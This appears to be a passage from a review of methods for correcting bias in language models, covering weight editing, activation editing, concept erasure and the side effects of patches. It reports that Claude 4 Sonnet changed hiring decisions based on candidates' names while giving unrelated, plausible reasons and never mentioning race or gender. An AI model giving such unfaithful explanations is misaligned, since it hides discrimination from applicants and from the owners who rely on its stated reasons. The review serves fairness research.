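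Martra and colleagues contrast this with Voria and colleagues' earlier study of BERT models, an older family of language models. Voria and colleagues selected neurons that pushed the model toward a particular stereotyped answer, and switching off one to three of them consistently made the model less confident in that answer. The direction in which a neuron pushes therefore matters a great deal. But to use a method based on direction, someone has to say in advance which answer is biased, and this brings back the problem of specifying the fault.

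Martra and colleagues ran the search in both English and Spanish, which helps show whether the selected neurons represent the bias or only the prompts. In the two Llama models, only about a quarter to a third of the top one percent of neurons were the same in both languages. Pruning the neurons found with English prompts would therefore leave most of those found with Spanish prompts in place.

Other researchers prune attention heads, the parts of a language model that carry information from one token to another. Hsu and colleagues compared FORGE with one such method on GPT-2. Pruning reduced bias by 74 percent but raised perplexity by 19 percent, while the second version of FORGE reduced bias by 94 percent and raised perplexity by 3 percent. They attribute the difference to the other functions of each removed head.

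### Many models fit the same edit

Ye and colleagues give a general reason why edits so often correct the given examples but miss related cases. An edit request specifies how the model should respond to certain text, and a perfect edit brings the divergence between the distribution of that text and the edited model to zero. A question outside the request has zero probability under that distribution, so the model's answer to it has no effect on the divergence. Two models can therefore fit the request perfectly and give opposite answers to that question, and further fitting will not favour the better one. Statisticians call such a model unidentifiable, because the data do not determine it.

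The earlier two-number layer is an example. The requested edit was to send (1, 0) to (0, 1). ROME's solution does this but also moves (0.6, 0.8) to (0, 1.4). A matrix with the rows (0, 0.75) and (1, 0.25) makes the same edit and leaves (0.6, 0.8) unchanged. However, it moves (0, 1) to (0.75, 0.25), while ROME's solution leaves (0, 1) unchanged. The request doesn't specify which of these two keys should stay the same.

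The model's behavior in other cases therefore depends on the other things that shape the solution, such as its existing weights, the choice of layer and the search procedure. Ye and colleagues call these influences inductive biases, meaning tendencies to prefer some solutions over others. ROME's rule of disturbing typical keys as little as possible is one of them. The rule is sensible, but it contains no information about which cases share the fault.

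To teach a model that Spike Hughes comes from Philadelphia, MEMIT ties the new value to a key that represents the subject, "Spike Hughes". But the edit fits equally well if the model learns to answer "Philadelphia" whenever his name comes up. Ye and colleagues tested this with questions about other facts, such as his profession. The edited models rated the inserted answer as more likely than the correct one in 70 to 75 percent of cases, depending on the model, compared with 2 to 6 percent before the edits. Questions about where other people came from were much less affected, at 18 to 21 percent after the edits and 10 to 16 percent before.

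In a second experiment, Ye and colleagues changed only how the method searches for the new value. MEMIT and many of its successors search in large steps, a setting copied from paper to paper, and this produces activations far outside the model's normal range. Ye and colleagues made the steps 50 times smaller and allowed more of them. The edits still succeeded, and the model gave the inserted answer in the wrong place less often. The smaller steps also did better on every measure than a variant of MEMIT with three extra constraints designed to prevent this problem.

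Adding examples narrows the range of solutions, because the model must answer every question in the request correctly. This works only for related cases that someone has thought to include. It also requires more data and computing, and with enough examples the edit becomes retraining.

### Better results in ordinary chat

Ye and colleagues also found opposing evidence. Most earlier tests gave the model an unfinished sentence and checked which word it predicted next. Ye and colleagues instead asked questions and let the model write a full reply, as people normally do with chatbots. Each question required combining the inserted fact with another fact. For Hughes, they asked what famous food is associated with the city he comes from. After the edit, the right answer is cheesesteaks.

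Another language model graded each reply from 0 to 5 on how well it used the new fact, and the scores given here are averages converted to a scale of 100. Its grades agreed closely with people's grades on a sample of 100 replies. Qwen3.5-9B, the most capable of the four models tested, scored 6.4 before an edit with ROME and 65.8 after it. After the edit, it received full marks on 56.7 percent of the questions and zero on 24.2 percent. With MEMIT, the four models scored 47, 52, 58 and 61, in order of general ability.

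Ye and colleagues think that a capable model can do part of the generalising itself. The edit has to supply only the first step, that Hughes comes from Philadelphia. The model writes this out, then uses what it already knows about Philadelphia. The edited Qwen model worked through the steps in this order in 81 percent of its correct answers. If they are right, edits may work better as models improve, and older tests that made models answer without reasoning underestimated how well edits would work in practice.

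A patch that fails on a quarter of such questions is still a poor correction. A score of zero usually meant that the model had reverted to the old fact, sometimes after stating the new one and retracting it. The chat test also used only questions for which the inserted fact was relevant. It did not repeat the questions about Hughes's profession, so it does not show whether those would still get the answer "Philadelphia" in a chat. And each model had received only one edit, whereas an owner will often need many.

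### From facts to bias

The identifiability argument also applies to bias, since it makes no assumption about what the examples are. If anything, a bias edit leaves more undetermined. A factual edit at least determines the answer to one question, while requiring two sentences to be equally likely does not determine how likely they should be.

The encouraging results from chat carry over less easily because they depend on the model stating the inserted fact and reasoning from it. Some biases may work like that. Suppose a hospital's chatbot gives the false answer that asthma protects people from pneumonia. An edit could replace that answer with the opposite one, and a capable model might then use the new answer correctly when discussing patients the edit never mentioned.

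Many biases affect a model's decisions without being statements it reasons from. A model that marks down women's applications may never write that women are worse at the job, and it may give plausible reasons for each rejection. An edit then has no sentence to replace, and the model's reasoning has no step that would use the correction. The pneumonia network did not reason in words at all, so its owner could not have relied on its reasoning to apply a correction.

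Spillover is an error when an edit about where Hughes was born changes the model's answer about his profession. A bias edit, however, should affect many inputs, because the same bias can appear in thousands of sentences. This may partly explain why repairing nine prompts reduced GPT-2's toxicity on 1,886 others. But an edit spreads to inputs with similar activations, which may not be the ones that share the fault. An edit that ties a new description to a group could also repeat MEMIT's error with Hughes. For example, the model could learn to call girls determined whenever they come up, replacing one stereotype with another.

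The experiments on bias leave this partly unresolved. The tests by Yan and colleagues are two years old and did not involve chat models. BiasEdit tested only single sentences with known labels, which Xu and colleagues acknowledge as a limitation now that most people use models that write at length. FORGE tested free continuations and provides the best evidence that a weight edit can generalize beyond its examples, but it measured toxicity. None of the three studies tested an edited model on a decision about a person, such as whom to interview or admit.

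An owner can still check how far an edit generalizes by testing the model on cases that weren't used to make the edit, including new wordings, other languages and the actual decision the model will make in use. If the edited model handles these cases correctly, the owner has some reason to think the edit corrected more of the fault than the examples covered.

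## Removing race or gender from the model's internal activations

To edit a model's weights, an owner has to supply examples of the behaviour to change, and the correction may not extend beyond them. The owner can instead edit the model's activations by choosing a concept that should not affect its decisions, such as an applicant's gender. A small program then removes that concept from the activations each time the model processes an input. In principle this works even in cases nobody has tested, because a model with no information about gender cannot discriminate by gender. But removing all of that information is hard, and the model needs it for some tasks.

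### Finding a concept direction and editing along it

To find the direction for gender, the owner runs the model on texts about women and texts about men, records the activations at one layer, and averages them for each group. The difference between the two averages, rescaled to length 1, is the concept direction u. For any activation v, the product v · u (multiply matching entries and add the results) gives its position along that direction. The simplest edit deletes this component:

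v′ = v − (v · u) u

Affine concept editing moves the component to a neutral value b:

v′ = v − (v · u − b) u

Here b is the midpoint between the two groups' average positions along the direction. Suppose the direction is (1, 0), texts about women average 3 along it, and texts about men average −1, so b = 1. For the activation (3, 1), the edit subtracts (3 − 1) × (1, 0), which gives (1, 1). The activation (−1, 1) also becomes (1, 1). Deletion would turn both into (0, 1). Both edits make the two activations identical, so they remove the same information and differ only in the constant they leave along the direction.

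That constant can matter a lot. If texts about women averaged 12 and texts about men 8, affine editing would give every input the value 10, which is normal for the model, while deletion would give every input 0, which later layers may never have received. Karvonen and Marks found in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability* (2025) that deletion worked on two language models but left Google's Gemma-3 models unable to give valid answers. They therefore used affine editing, with one direction for race and one for gender, at every layer and token.

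### The hiring experiment

Karvonen and Marks gave language models 111 real information technology résumés and asked whether to interview each candidate. Each résumé had several versions that differed only in the name and pronouns, which suggested a Black or white, male or female candidate. Any gap in interview rates between versions was therefore bias, meaning that the model relied on a feature that should not affect the decision.

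Every prompt also contained one of four anti-bias instructions: a reminder that discrimination is illegal, a warning against favouring or disfavouring any group, an instruction to check the assessment for hidden assumptions, or a long statement of fair hiring principles. When the prompt contained little else, the instructions seemed to work, with gaps of about two percentage points or less.

The researchers then made the prompts more realistic. They added the company's name, the job's location and a description of the company's culture from its careers page, and in some tests they told the model to accept only the top 10 percent of candidates. Gaps in interview rates rose to as much as 12 points, and to 15 with particular instructions. Mistral Small 24B's racial gap rose from 2 points to 11. Three commercial models, GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash, developed gaps of 6 to 9 points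 when they answered only yes or no. Asking for a sentence or two of reasoning before the answer removed those gaps, but they returned when the prompt also called for highly selective hiring. An owner who tested only the simple prompts would have concluded that the instructions had solved the problem.

Whenever a gap appeared, it favoured Black over white candidates and women over men. The researchers suspected that the language about diversity on Meta's careers page was the cause, but the gaps stayed about the same size after they deleted it. Similar gaps appeared for a job at Palantir in Texas.

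Editing the activations of four open models reduced the race and gender gaps to under 1 point in most cases and under 2.5 points in all. The race and gender directions used in the edit came from a separate set of invented scenarios, so the edit carried over to real résumés and new prompts.

The edit also worked when the résumés had no names. The researchers added membership of an alumni network at a historically Black college (Howard or Morehouse) or a mostly white one (Georgetown or Emory). The models favoured candidates from the historically Black colleges. Deleting names from applications would not have prevented this gap, but the edit removed most of it. Because the edit used a race direction derived from other texts, this result suggests that the models were inferring race from the college, and not only responding to its prestige or region.

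The edit had costs, which differed between models:

| Model | Score on a general knowledge test, before → after | Candidates accepted with realistic prompts, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral Small 24B | 79.9% → 79.8% | 39.7% → 32.9% |
| Gemma-2 27B | 75.7% → 75.2% | 79.6% → 79.3% |
| Gemma-3 27B | 77.3% → 76.2% | 83.1% → 86.7% |
| Gemma-3 12B | 73.2% → 69.5% | 53.5% → 67.0% |

Karvonen and Marks attribute the changes in acceptance rates mainly to the correction of bias, but that cannot fully explain the change for Gemma-3 12B. Raising the acceptance rate of the disfavoured half of the candidates by 12 points, to match the other half, raises the average by 6. Even if the model had 12-point gaps for both race and gender, closing them this way would add about 12 points, but its acceptance rate rose by 13.5. The edited model treated the groups alike but selected a quarter more people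 for interview, so an employer would have to check which additional candidates it was accepting. With the simple prompts, where there was little bias to correct, no model's acceptance rate changed by more than 1.8 points.

The experiment also covered only two races and two genders, and most prompts had no detailed job description. The edit requires access to activations. A company that rents a commercial model over the internet normally lacks that access and can only write instructions, the method that failed.

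### Written reasons that never mention race or gender

An employer may not be able to catch the bias by reading the model's reasons. Karvonen and Marks searched the written reasoning of three commercial models in conditions where interview rates clearly differed, first for keywords and then by having GPT-4o read it. Neither search found any mention of race or gender.

They then tested Claude 4 Sonnet, which can reason at length before answering, in a setting where it favoured Black and female candidates by 10 to 11 points. For 63 résumés, its decision flipped when only the name and pronouns changed, and it never acknowledged this in its reasoning. One of these résumés showed 20 years of technical work, mostly for the military. The model accepted the candidate when the name was Tamika Williams, writing that the skills would transfer to a private company, but rejected the candidate when the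 name was Todd Baker, citing a lack of experience at modern technology companies.

Each explanation is plausible on its own, and the bias is visible only when the two decisions are side by side, so an owner has to test with paired applications. *Biases in the Blind Spot* (2026) extends such tests beyond names by having a language model write two versions of a résumé that differ in a chosen concept, such as where the applicant lives.

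Even paired tests can mislead if the owner looks only at the average gap. Suppose a model rejects ten people only because they are Black and ten others only because they are white. Its interview rates are equal, although race decided 20 cases. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (2026), an audit of 14 models, counts such cases separately. Every audited model released since July 2024, including those with an average gap close to zero, gave different answers to the two versions of at least 547 applications. Karvonen and Marks report average gaps, which do not show how many individual decisions still depended on race after their edit.

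That audit supports their finding about direction, though its gaps were much smaller. GPT-3.5-turbo, from 2023, favoured white candidates by 2.1 points, while the models released since July 2024 either showed no clear gap or favoured Black candidates (by 3 points for Llama 3.1 8B). The evidence on gender is less consistent. *Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions* (2026) describes an earlier study in which seven of ten models marked men down in at least one industry, but also reports a contrary result, and suggests that the direction depends on how the task and job are worded. This uncertainty favours editing activations over adding points to one group's scores, because an owner can move every candidate's activations to the midpoint without knowing which group the model disfavours.

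### Weaker results in smaller models

Nguyen and Tan (2025) had less success in *On the Effectiveness and Generalization of Race Representations for Debiasing High-Stakes Decisions*. They asked two small models, Gemma 2B and Llama 3.2 3B, to decide on invented university and job applications with names that suggested an Asian, Black, Latino or white applicant. Gemma admitted 62 percent of white applicants and 50 percent of Black applicants with the same range of qualifications.

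Instructions did even worse here. Telling Gemma not to discriminate by race, gender or religion more than doubled its measured bias in hiring. Stronger wording made it reject every applicant for a job.

To find where the model represented race, the researchers did not compare averages. They searched for a group of directions, called a subspace, that controlled the decision:

1. Take two applications, and copy the part of the activations that lies in the candidate subspace from one to the other.
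2. Check whether the model now decides as it would if the second application had the first applicant's name.
3. Adjust the subspace until this happens as often as possible.

In Gemma, the best subspace had 500 of the 2,048 dimensions and produced the expected decision in about 85 percent of cases. Replacing each applicant's values in the subspace with the average over all races reduced measured bias by 57 percent in admissions and 38 percent in hiring.

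In Gemma, averaging raised the admission rate for Black applicants from 50 to 63 percent and lowered the rate for white applicants from 62 to 57.5 percent, so a 12-point gap favoring white applicants became a gap of about 5 points favoring Black applicants. Deleting the subspace worked better in admissions, where it reduced bias by 81 percent, but it made Gemma reject everyone in hiring. In Llama, averaging reduced bias by 32 percent in admissions and failed in hiring.

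Transfer between tasks was also unreliable. The subspace found in admissions reduced Gemma's bias in hiring by 63 percent. But when Nguyen and Tan presented the same admissions information as a bulleted list instead of a paragraph, averaging raised Gemma's rejection rate from 59 percent to about 96 percent.

Karvonen and Marks knew of this result and took their directions from synthetic texts partly to see whether the problem would recur. It did not, which may be because their models were four to thirteen times larger or because they edited the activations differently. They edited one direction per concept at every layer and token, while Nguyen and Tan edited hundreds of dimensions at one layer and only for the last token. Nobody has varied these factors one at a time, and the later audits of hiring models measured bias without repeating the edit. An owner should therefore expect to test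 the edit on each model and each form of prompt.

### Information that survives the edit

A gap in decisions can shrink while the information behind it remains. *Lipstick on a Pig* (Gonen and Goldberg, 2019) showed this for word vectors, an older technique that gives each word a fixed list of numbers, with similar lists for words used in similar contexts. The standard method for removing gender bias deleted the component along the direction from "she" to "he" from the vector of every word that should be neutral, such as "nurse". This eliminated the bias by the standard measure, which was the size of that component.

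Gonen and Goldberg took the 1,000 words that had been most biased before the deletion, half male and half female, and used a program to sort their edited vectors into two clusters without gender labels. The clusters matched the words' original gender in 92.5 percent of cases, compared with 99.9 percent for the original vectors and about 50 percent for random sorting. In another test, a classifier trained on 1,000 edited words predicted the original gender of 4,000 others with 89 percent accuracy. Accuracy was higher, at 97 percent, for a second debiasing method, which trained the vectors to concentrate gender in one removable number.

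The reason is that stereotyped words resemble each other in many ways. Suppose each word has two numbers, the first for its position between "she" and "he" and the second for some other pattern of use:

| Word | Before | After deletion |
|---|---|---|
| nurse | (−2, 3) | (0, 3) |
| receptionist | (−1, 2) | (0, 2) |
| captain | (2, −3) | (0, −3) |

"Nurse" is no longer nearer to "she" than to "he", but it is still close to "receptionist" and far from "captain". As Gonen and Goldberg point out, a program that screens résumés could learn from such clusters to prefer men, without using the words "he" and "she". The direction was a good way to measure the bias, but the bias also appeared elsewhere.

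*LEACE* (Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues, 2023) proves that an edit to the activations prevents every linear classifier from predicting gender better than a constant guess, as measured by the usual penalties in training, if and only if it gives men and women the same average activations. A linear classifier scores each person with a weighted sum of the activations, and the average of a weighted sum is the weighted sum of the averages. Men and women with the same average activations therefore have the same average score, whatever the weights.

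Their method, also called LEACE, makes the averages equal while changing the activations as little as possible. It rescales the activations so that they vary equally in every direction, deletes the direction that separates the groups, and reverses the rescaling. Karvonen and Marks also rescale when they compute their direction, but do not reverse the rescaling. This direction generally differs from the one that separates the averages, so their edit doesn't have the same guarantee.

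LEACE itself guarantees less than "no linear classifier" may suggest:

- It does not cover nonlinear classifiers. Suppose women's activations are (1, 1) or (−1, −1), and men's are (1, −1) or (−1, 1), all equally common. Both groups average (0, 0), but multiplying the two numbers gives 1 for every woman and −1 for every man. Most of the layers in a language model are nonlinear and could in principle make use of this.
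- It holds exactly only for the data used to compute the edit. An auditor who shows that a linear classifier fails on those same data has only confirmed the arithmetic.
- It equalises average scores for all men and all women, but not for men and women who are equally qualified.

The last of these limits appeared in an experiment with short biographies. Belrose and colleagues trained a classifier to predict each person's profession from a language model's activations, and measured how much the share of correct predictions differed between men and women in the same profession. LEACE reduced this gap from 0.198 to 0.084, while accuracy fell only from 79.3 to 77.3 percent. When they retrained the classifier on the edited activations, accuracy recovered slightly but the gap rose to 0.158, so about two-thirds of the improvement disappeared.

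This helps explain why the hiring results were good even though some of the information survived. The later layers of a trained model read gender from the places in the activations where training put it. If the owner removes it there and leaves the rest of the model fixed, the decisions can become much more equal even though traces remain elsewhere. Further training can teach the model to use those traces, so fine-tuning can weaken this kind of correction too.

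Other differences between groups can persist unnoticed. *Who Do Language Models Think Is Competent?* (2026) identifies a direction for expertise in the activations of several models and shows that shifting activations along it changes the models' hiring decisions. These internal signals differed between demographic groups even where the models' decisions did not directly show a difference. This fits the finding that a model can look fair with one prompt and biased with a longer one.

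### When the task depends on the concept

In the hiring experiment, race and gender were irrelevant by design, because the résumés were otherwise the same. In medicine, sex can be relevant. A haemoglobin level of 12.5 grams per decilitre is normal for a woman but counts as mild anaemia in a man, so a model that cannot represent sex will get one of them wrong. The owner of a general-purpose model can switch the edit on for hiring and off for medical questions, since it leaves the weights unchanged. But a medical model may need the patient's sex for one part of a diagnosis and be biased by it in another.

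He, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Erasing the Wrong Thing*, measured what is lost through erasure in such cases. Their concern was privacy. A hospital might want to share the activations that a model computes from chest X-rays, so that others can detect collapsed lungs, without revealing which patients have had a chest tube inserted. But chest tubes are used to treat collapsed lungs, and in their data 88 percent of the images with a tube showed a collapsed lung, compared with 11 percent of the others.

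A score that averages 1 for patients with a collapsed lung and 0 for everyone else will average 0.88 for patients with a tube and 0.11 for those without. LEACE requires those two averages to be equal, so if the score still separates sick from healthy patients within each group, it must be 0.77 lower for everyone with a tube. A patient with a collapsed lung and a tube then scores 0.23, close to the 0 of a healthy patient without a tube. The score still depends on tubes after the edit, because having one now lowers the score among patients with the same diagnosis.

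He and colleagues prove that when the concept is associated with the diagnosis, a useful linear score cannot give groups equal averages both across the whole population and among patients with the same diagnosis. For example, if a disease affects 20 percent of the men a hospital tests and 10 percent of the women, a useful linear score from which LEACE has removed sex must rate men lower, on average, than women with the same diagnosis.

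After the edit, linear classifiers became much worse at detecting a collapsed lung, with the area under the curve falling from 0.907 to 0.731. They also became worse at telling untreated patients from healthy ones, falling from 0.886 to 0.808. The first loss might be defended as the removal of a shortcut, since looking for tubes fails for untreated patients, who most need the diagnosis. That defence doesn't cover the second loss, because the shortcut never helped with that task. Nonlinear classifiers lost much less in detecting a collapsed lung, falling from 0.918 to 0.897. They could also still detect tubes among patients with the same diagnosis, with an area of 0.771 compared with 0.870 before the edit, so the edit had only partly hidden the tubes from them.

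He and colleagues propose removing only the differences that remain among patients with the same diagnosis. This restored the linear score to 0.865 and left tubes about as hard to detect as LEACE had. It is also the more sensible target for correcting bias, because it allows groups to differ on average when their illnesses do. The method requires records of both the concept and the true diagnosis, with enough cases of every combination, but images with a tube and no collapsed lung were rare. Any errors in the recorded outcomes also carry over into the correction. In tests on 85 pairs of facial attributes, most of them weakly associated, the advantage was clear only for the strongly associated pairs.

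Erasing a concept also cannot give a model a relationship that is missing from its data. Removing asthma from the pneumonia network's activations would have had the same weakness as removing it from the inputs.

### Editing individual attention heads

Later work tries to limit the damage by editing less of the model. *Toward Localizing and Repairing Bias in Transformer Attention Heads* (Jahan, 2026), a pilot study, ranks the attention heads of four small language models by how strongly they respond when "he" and "she" are swapped in a sentence. For each of the top 20 heads, the method finds the four directions in which the head's output changes most between the two versions and deletes only those.

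The main measure was the average difference between the model's confidence in the two pronouns, on a scale from 0 to 100. It fell from 46.0 to 19.1 in BERT, from 15.3 to 9.8 in GPT-2, and by more than half in the other two models. Language ability declined much less than when Jahan switched off whole heads. GPT-2's error measure on ordinary text rose by 6 percent, compared with 35 percent after switching off heads.

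These results show that removing part of a head does less harm than removing all of it. They are weaker evidence that bias fell, because Jahan used the same collection of sentences to choose the heads, find the directions and measure the outcome. On StereoSet, which tests stereotypes more broadly, scores changed inconsistently, with BERT and GPT-2 getting slightly worse. Jahan does not claim that the edited models would make fairer decisions in use.

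*What Does a Bias Head Measure?* (Alam, 2026) questions whether methods of this kind find bias at all. It audits a related method, which asks a model questions such as whether men or women are more trustworthy, labels an answer unfair if it chooses a group, and switches off the heads most active in unfair answers. When answers were very short, the unfair ones were almost exactly those that named a group, so the data could not show whether a head was responding to bias or to the group's name. The wording of the prompt explained 64 percent of the variation in the heads' scores. Jahan's pairs have a similar problem, since a head that responds to a change of pronoun may simply be tracking pronouns.

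Alam switched off sets of heads in two models with seven and eight billion parameters, and no set that Alam could properly evaluate reduced unfair answers. One set appeared to reduce them by 12.7 percentage points, but 31 percent of the model's answers had become impossible to classify. Such answers can make a broken model look fair. If 70 of 100 answers are unfair and an edit turns a random 30 of the 100 into nonsense, about 49 unfair answers remain. The rate appears to fall from 70 to 49 percent, but it is still about 70 percent among the answers that make sense. Nguyen and Tan's measure has a similar weakness, since it gave Gemma a perfect bias score of zero when Gemma rejected every applicant. An owner who tests such an edit has to count unusable answers separately and check that the model still accepts a reasonable share of people.

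## Side effects, and what happens as patches accumulate

An owner who has patched a gender bias will usually check whether that bias has fallen and whether the model still gives usable answers. Neither check shows whether the patch also changed how the model treats race or religion. Researchers call such unintended changes spillover. Spillover matters more as patches accumulate, because each new patch can disturb the behaviour that earlier ones corrected.

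### Patching one bias and measuring the others

*No Free Lunch in Language Model Bias Mitigation* (Chand, Baca and Ferrara, 2025) tested four patching methods on ten language models. Each patch targeted one of four biases (gender, race, religion or profession), making 160 interventions. The study measured all four biases after each intervention, which gave 640 evaluations, 160 of the targeted bias and 480 of the other three.

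One method, BiasEdit, changed weights. Two others deleted a concept direction from the activations, one at the second-to-last layer and the other at the last five layers. The fourth put a request to avoid the bias in front of the text.

The measurements came from StereoSet. One of its items begins "My neighbor is Hispanic" and has three possible continuations: a stereotype ("He doesn't speak English"), an anti-stereotype ("He went to college and is a teacher") and an irrelevant sentence ("Dogs have funny tails"). As in the earlier tests of BiasEdit, the ideal stereotype score is 50. The language score here is the percentage of items where the model finds at least one of the first two continuations more likely than the irrelevant one. A third score combines them:

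combined score = language score × min(stereotype score, 100 − stereotype score) / 50

A model with a language score of 90 and a stereotype score of 60 has a combined score of 90 × 40/50 = 72. If a patch lowers the stereotype score to 55 and leaves the language score at 90, the combined score rises to 81. If the patch also lowers the language score to 80, the combined score is 72 again.

The combined score for the targeted bias improved significantly in only 20.6 percent of interventions (33 of 160). The score for the other biases got significantly worse in 31.5 percent of evaluations (about 151 of 480), so each patch worsened the score for nearly one of the three untargeted biases on average. Patches for profession bias even lowered the combined score for that bias, by an average of 3.16 points.

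The combined score can fall without any increase in bias, so the 31.5 percent is not the share of cases in which other biases grew. Suppose a gender patch leaves the stereotype score for race at 60 but lowers the language score from 90 to 80. The combined score for race falls from 72 to 64, although the model is no more biased about race. Language scores fell in seven of the ten models, which probably explains some of the damage. But Chand and colleagues also looked at stereotype scores alone, and found that many patches reduced the targeted stereotypes and increased others.

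BiasEdit lowered the targeted stereotype score in 72.5 percent of its runs, compared with 35 to 45 percent for the other three methods. This test is lenient, since it counts a fall from 50 to 40 as a success. A change that moved scores up or down at random would pass about half the time, so the results are little evidence that the other three methods reliably reduced stereotypes. BiasEdit did better, but its editor networks had the advantage of training on StereoSet examples. Its effects also varied far more than those of the other methods.

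There are several reasons not to treat these percentages as typical of patching in general:

- The models had one to seven billion parameters. The smaller ones generally lost more language ability, so today's much larger models may suffer less.
- Only 78 items concerned religion, so a change in four answers moves that score by five points. Religion also had the largest spillovers in both directions.
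- Critics dispute whether StereoSet measures harmful bias. In the example above, speaking no English and being a teacher are not opposites, so a model could prefer either sentence for reasons that have nothing to do with stereotypes.
- The activation edits were fairly crude. They used directions computed from short phrases such as "He is" and "She is", and only in the final layers. Karvonen and Marks edited every layer and reduced hiring gaps to under 2.5 points.

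The study provides good evidence that owners need to measure other biases after a patch, but much less evidence about how often a carefully made patch does harm.

### Factual edits that affected some groups more than others

An older study looked at who is affected by spillover. Halevy, Sotnikova and colleagues (2024), in *Flex Tape Can't Fix That*, edited biographical facts and then asked the models about other people. For example, they changed the native language of Thomas Joannes Stieltjes from Dutch to English and checked whether the model still believed that Barack Obama's native language was English. They calculated the model's confidence before and after the edit:

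confidence = probability of the correct answer (English) − probability of the edited person's old answer (Dutch)

If confidence falls, the model has become less sure of a fact that the edit should not have affected.

Halevy and colleagues concluded that edited models became less confident about facts concerning Asian and African people especially. In one experiment, they edited the language model GPT-J with MEND, a method in which a trained network computes the edit. Changing one person's citizenship to an African or Asian country made the model less sure of the citizenship of Black and East Asian people from those continents. The edits had much less effect on its confidence about citizens of North American countries, possibly because it had seen more text about them. Fine-tuning, by contrast, did the most damage to facts about North Americans and Europeans.

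Edits also disturbed other facts about the same person. GPT-J originally ranked the correct field of work first for 24 percent of the people tested. After gender edits, this share fell to 7 percent with MEMIT and 2 percent with MEND.

These models are now several generations old, and none of the edits was meant to correct a bias, but the lesson for measuring locality still applies. Suppose a patch changes 20 of 1,000 unrelated answers, which gives a locality of 98 percent. If 50 of the 1,000 answers concern one ethnic group and all 20 changes are among those 50, the patch has changed 40 percent of the answers about that group. An owner should therefore calculate locality separately for each group.

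### Whether entangled concepts explain the spillover

Chand and colleagues attribute spillover to entanglement, meaning that a model does not represent gender, race and religion separately, so changing one disturbs the others. They did not test this explanation, which combines two different ideas. One is that concepts may be associated in the training data, as when texts about religion also discuss ethnicity. The other is superposition, in which the network may use the same neurons for unrelated concepts because it has too few to give each its own. Under superposition, a gender patch could disturb almost anything, and the model's owner would have little idea what to test.

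Superposition has been the leading explanation for neurons that respond to several unrelated things. Nick Cammarata, who works at the interpretability company Goodfire and helped develop the idea, now thinks he misread the evidence. A famous neuron in an early image model responded to both cats and cars, and Cammarata believes it was detecting a V shape common to both, according to *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026).

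In his October 2026 essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata makes the same argument about language models. He estimates that about 90 percent of the neurons in Qwen3-32B have one main job, counting positive and negative activations separately. Another 7 percent or so have two related jobs, and 2 to 4 percent are not yet understood. He argues that many apparent mixtures are ordinary growth from one idea to a neighbouring one. For example, one neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and finally "do it yourself". He calls this a working hypothesis and says the percentages depend on what counts as one job.

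Other work partly supports Cammarata. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1 percent or fewer of the sampled cases. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) found that neurons gave as sparse a description of the model as sparse autoencoders, which are extra networks trained to split activations into separate concepts. *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), a technical companion to Cammarata's essay from his own group, found that most neurons have a single dominant role but some have mixed roles.

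*Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* reports that several researchers are unconvinced. Jacob Hilton, of the Alignment Research Center, estimated that people understand less than 0.01 percent of a leading model's workings, and Chris Potts of Stanford University called the essay little more than a hunch. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind also disputes it, according to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean'* (2026). Another objection is that even if every neuron is readable, there are too many for anyone to read for each token. In *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, inneratom-ai (2026) measured how many neurons a model must keep active per token to limit the rise in its prediction error to 2.9 percent. The smallest Gemma 3 model needed about 14,000 and the largest about 286,000.

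Spillover does not require superposition, so the dispute matters less for patching. Shone and Dunlap describe a neuron that adds the name "John" both when the model recalls the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and when it recalls who wrote the fourth Gospel. The neuron does one simple thing, but switching it off to correct one of those facts could damage the other. Similarly, a neuron that represented traditionally female occupations would affect text about both gender and profession.

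If Cammarata is right, spillover should fall mainly on related matters, which would help owners decide what to test. Faults would still be hard to isolate. Shone and Dunlap found that making a model get a fact wrong usually takes changes to many neurons. The StereoSet results do not settle the dispute, because a patch that damages a model's language in general will lower the combined score for every bias at once, whether or not the concepts are entangled.

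### A repair with few side effects

A recent case from particle physics shows that a patch can remove almost all of a fault and leave the rest of a model nearly unchanged. Bonnet-Guerrini, Ioannou-Nikolaides and Petersen (2026), in *Weight-space programming and mechanistic interpretability for model editing in particle physics*, studied OmniLearned, a model that classifies jets, the sprays of particles produced in collisions. They set it to accept 80 percent of the jets from a particle called the W boson. Adding a single photon with 0.1 percent of the jet's momentum cut this to 54 percent, although a photon that weak should make no difference.

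They traced the fault to the training data. Two of the datasets had different lower limits on the energy of the particles they included. The model had learned that a very low-energy photon meant the jet came from the second dataset, and this overrode the other evidence about the jet.

The researchers compared three ways of changing the weights: fine-tuning part of the model, removing three directions they had found with sparse autoencoders, and having AI agents edit the weights with at most 50 queries to a testing tool. They also tried a filter that deletes very weak neutral particles before the jet reaches the model. Both "response" columns are relative to the original model.

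| Repair | W jets accepted after adding a photon | Response to weak particles | Response to real physical changes | Weights changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 54% | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Fine-tuning | 79% | 0.06 | 0.90 | 63,240 |
| Removing three directions | 78% | 0.11 | 0.78 | 1,533 |
| Edits by AI agents (median of three runs) | 79% | 0.05 | 1.01 | 10,122 |
| Filter on the input | 79% | 0.01 | 1 | 0 |

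All three weight repairs removed most of the fault, and the agents' edits had almost no measured side effects. None of the repairs changed accuracy on ordinary jets much. The main side effect of removing the three directions was to make the model 22 percent less responsive to real differences between jets. The accuracy test would have missed this, and the researchers found it only because they measured responsiveness too. They say fine-tuning also gives no guarantee for behaviour that nobody tested.

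The conditions were also unusually favourable. The fault had a simple trigger, and the researchers could create as many test cases as they liked and knew the right answer to each. The input filter worked best when the right answers were available. A third of the error remained when agents knew only what the flaw was, compared with 12 percent when they could look up the correct predictions. The owner of a biased hiring model is usually able to describe the fault but has no correct model to consult.

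Repeated runs of the same instructions also produced edits whose remaining error differed by up to a factor of three, so an owner would have to test each edit, no matter how well the method had worked before.

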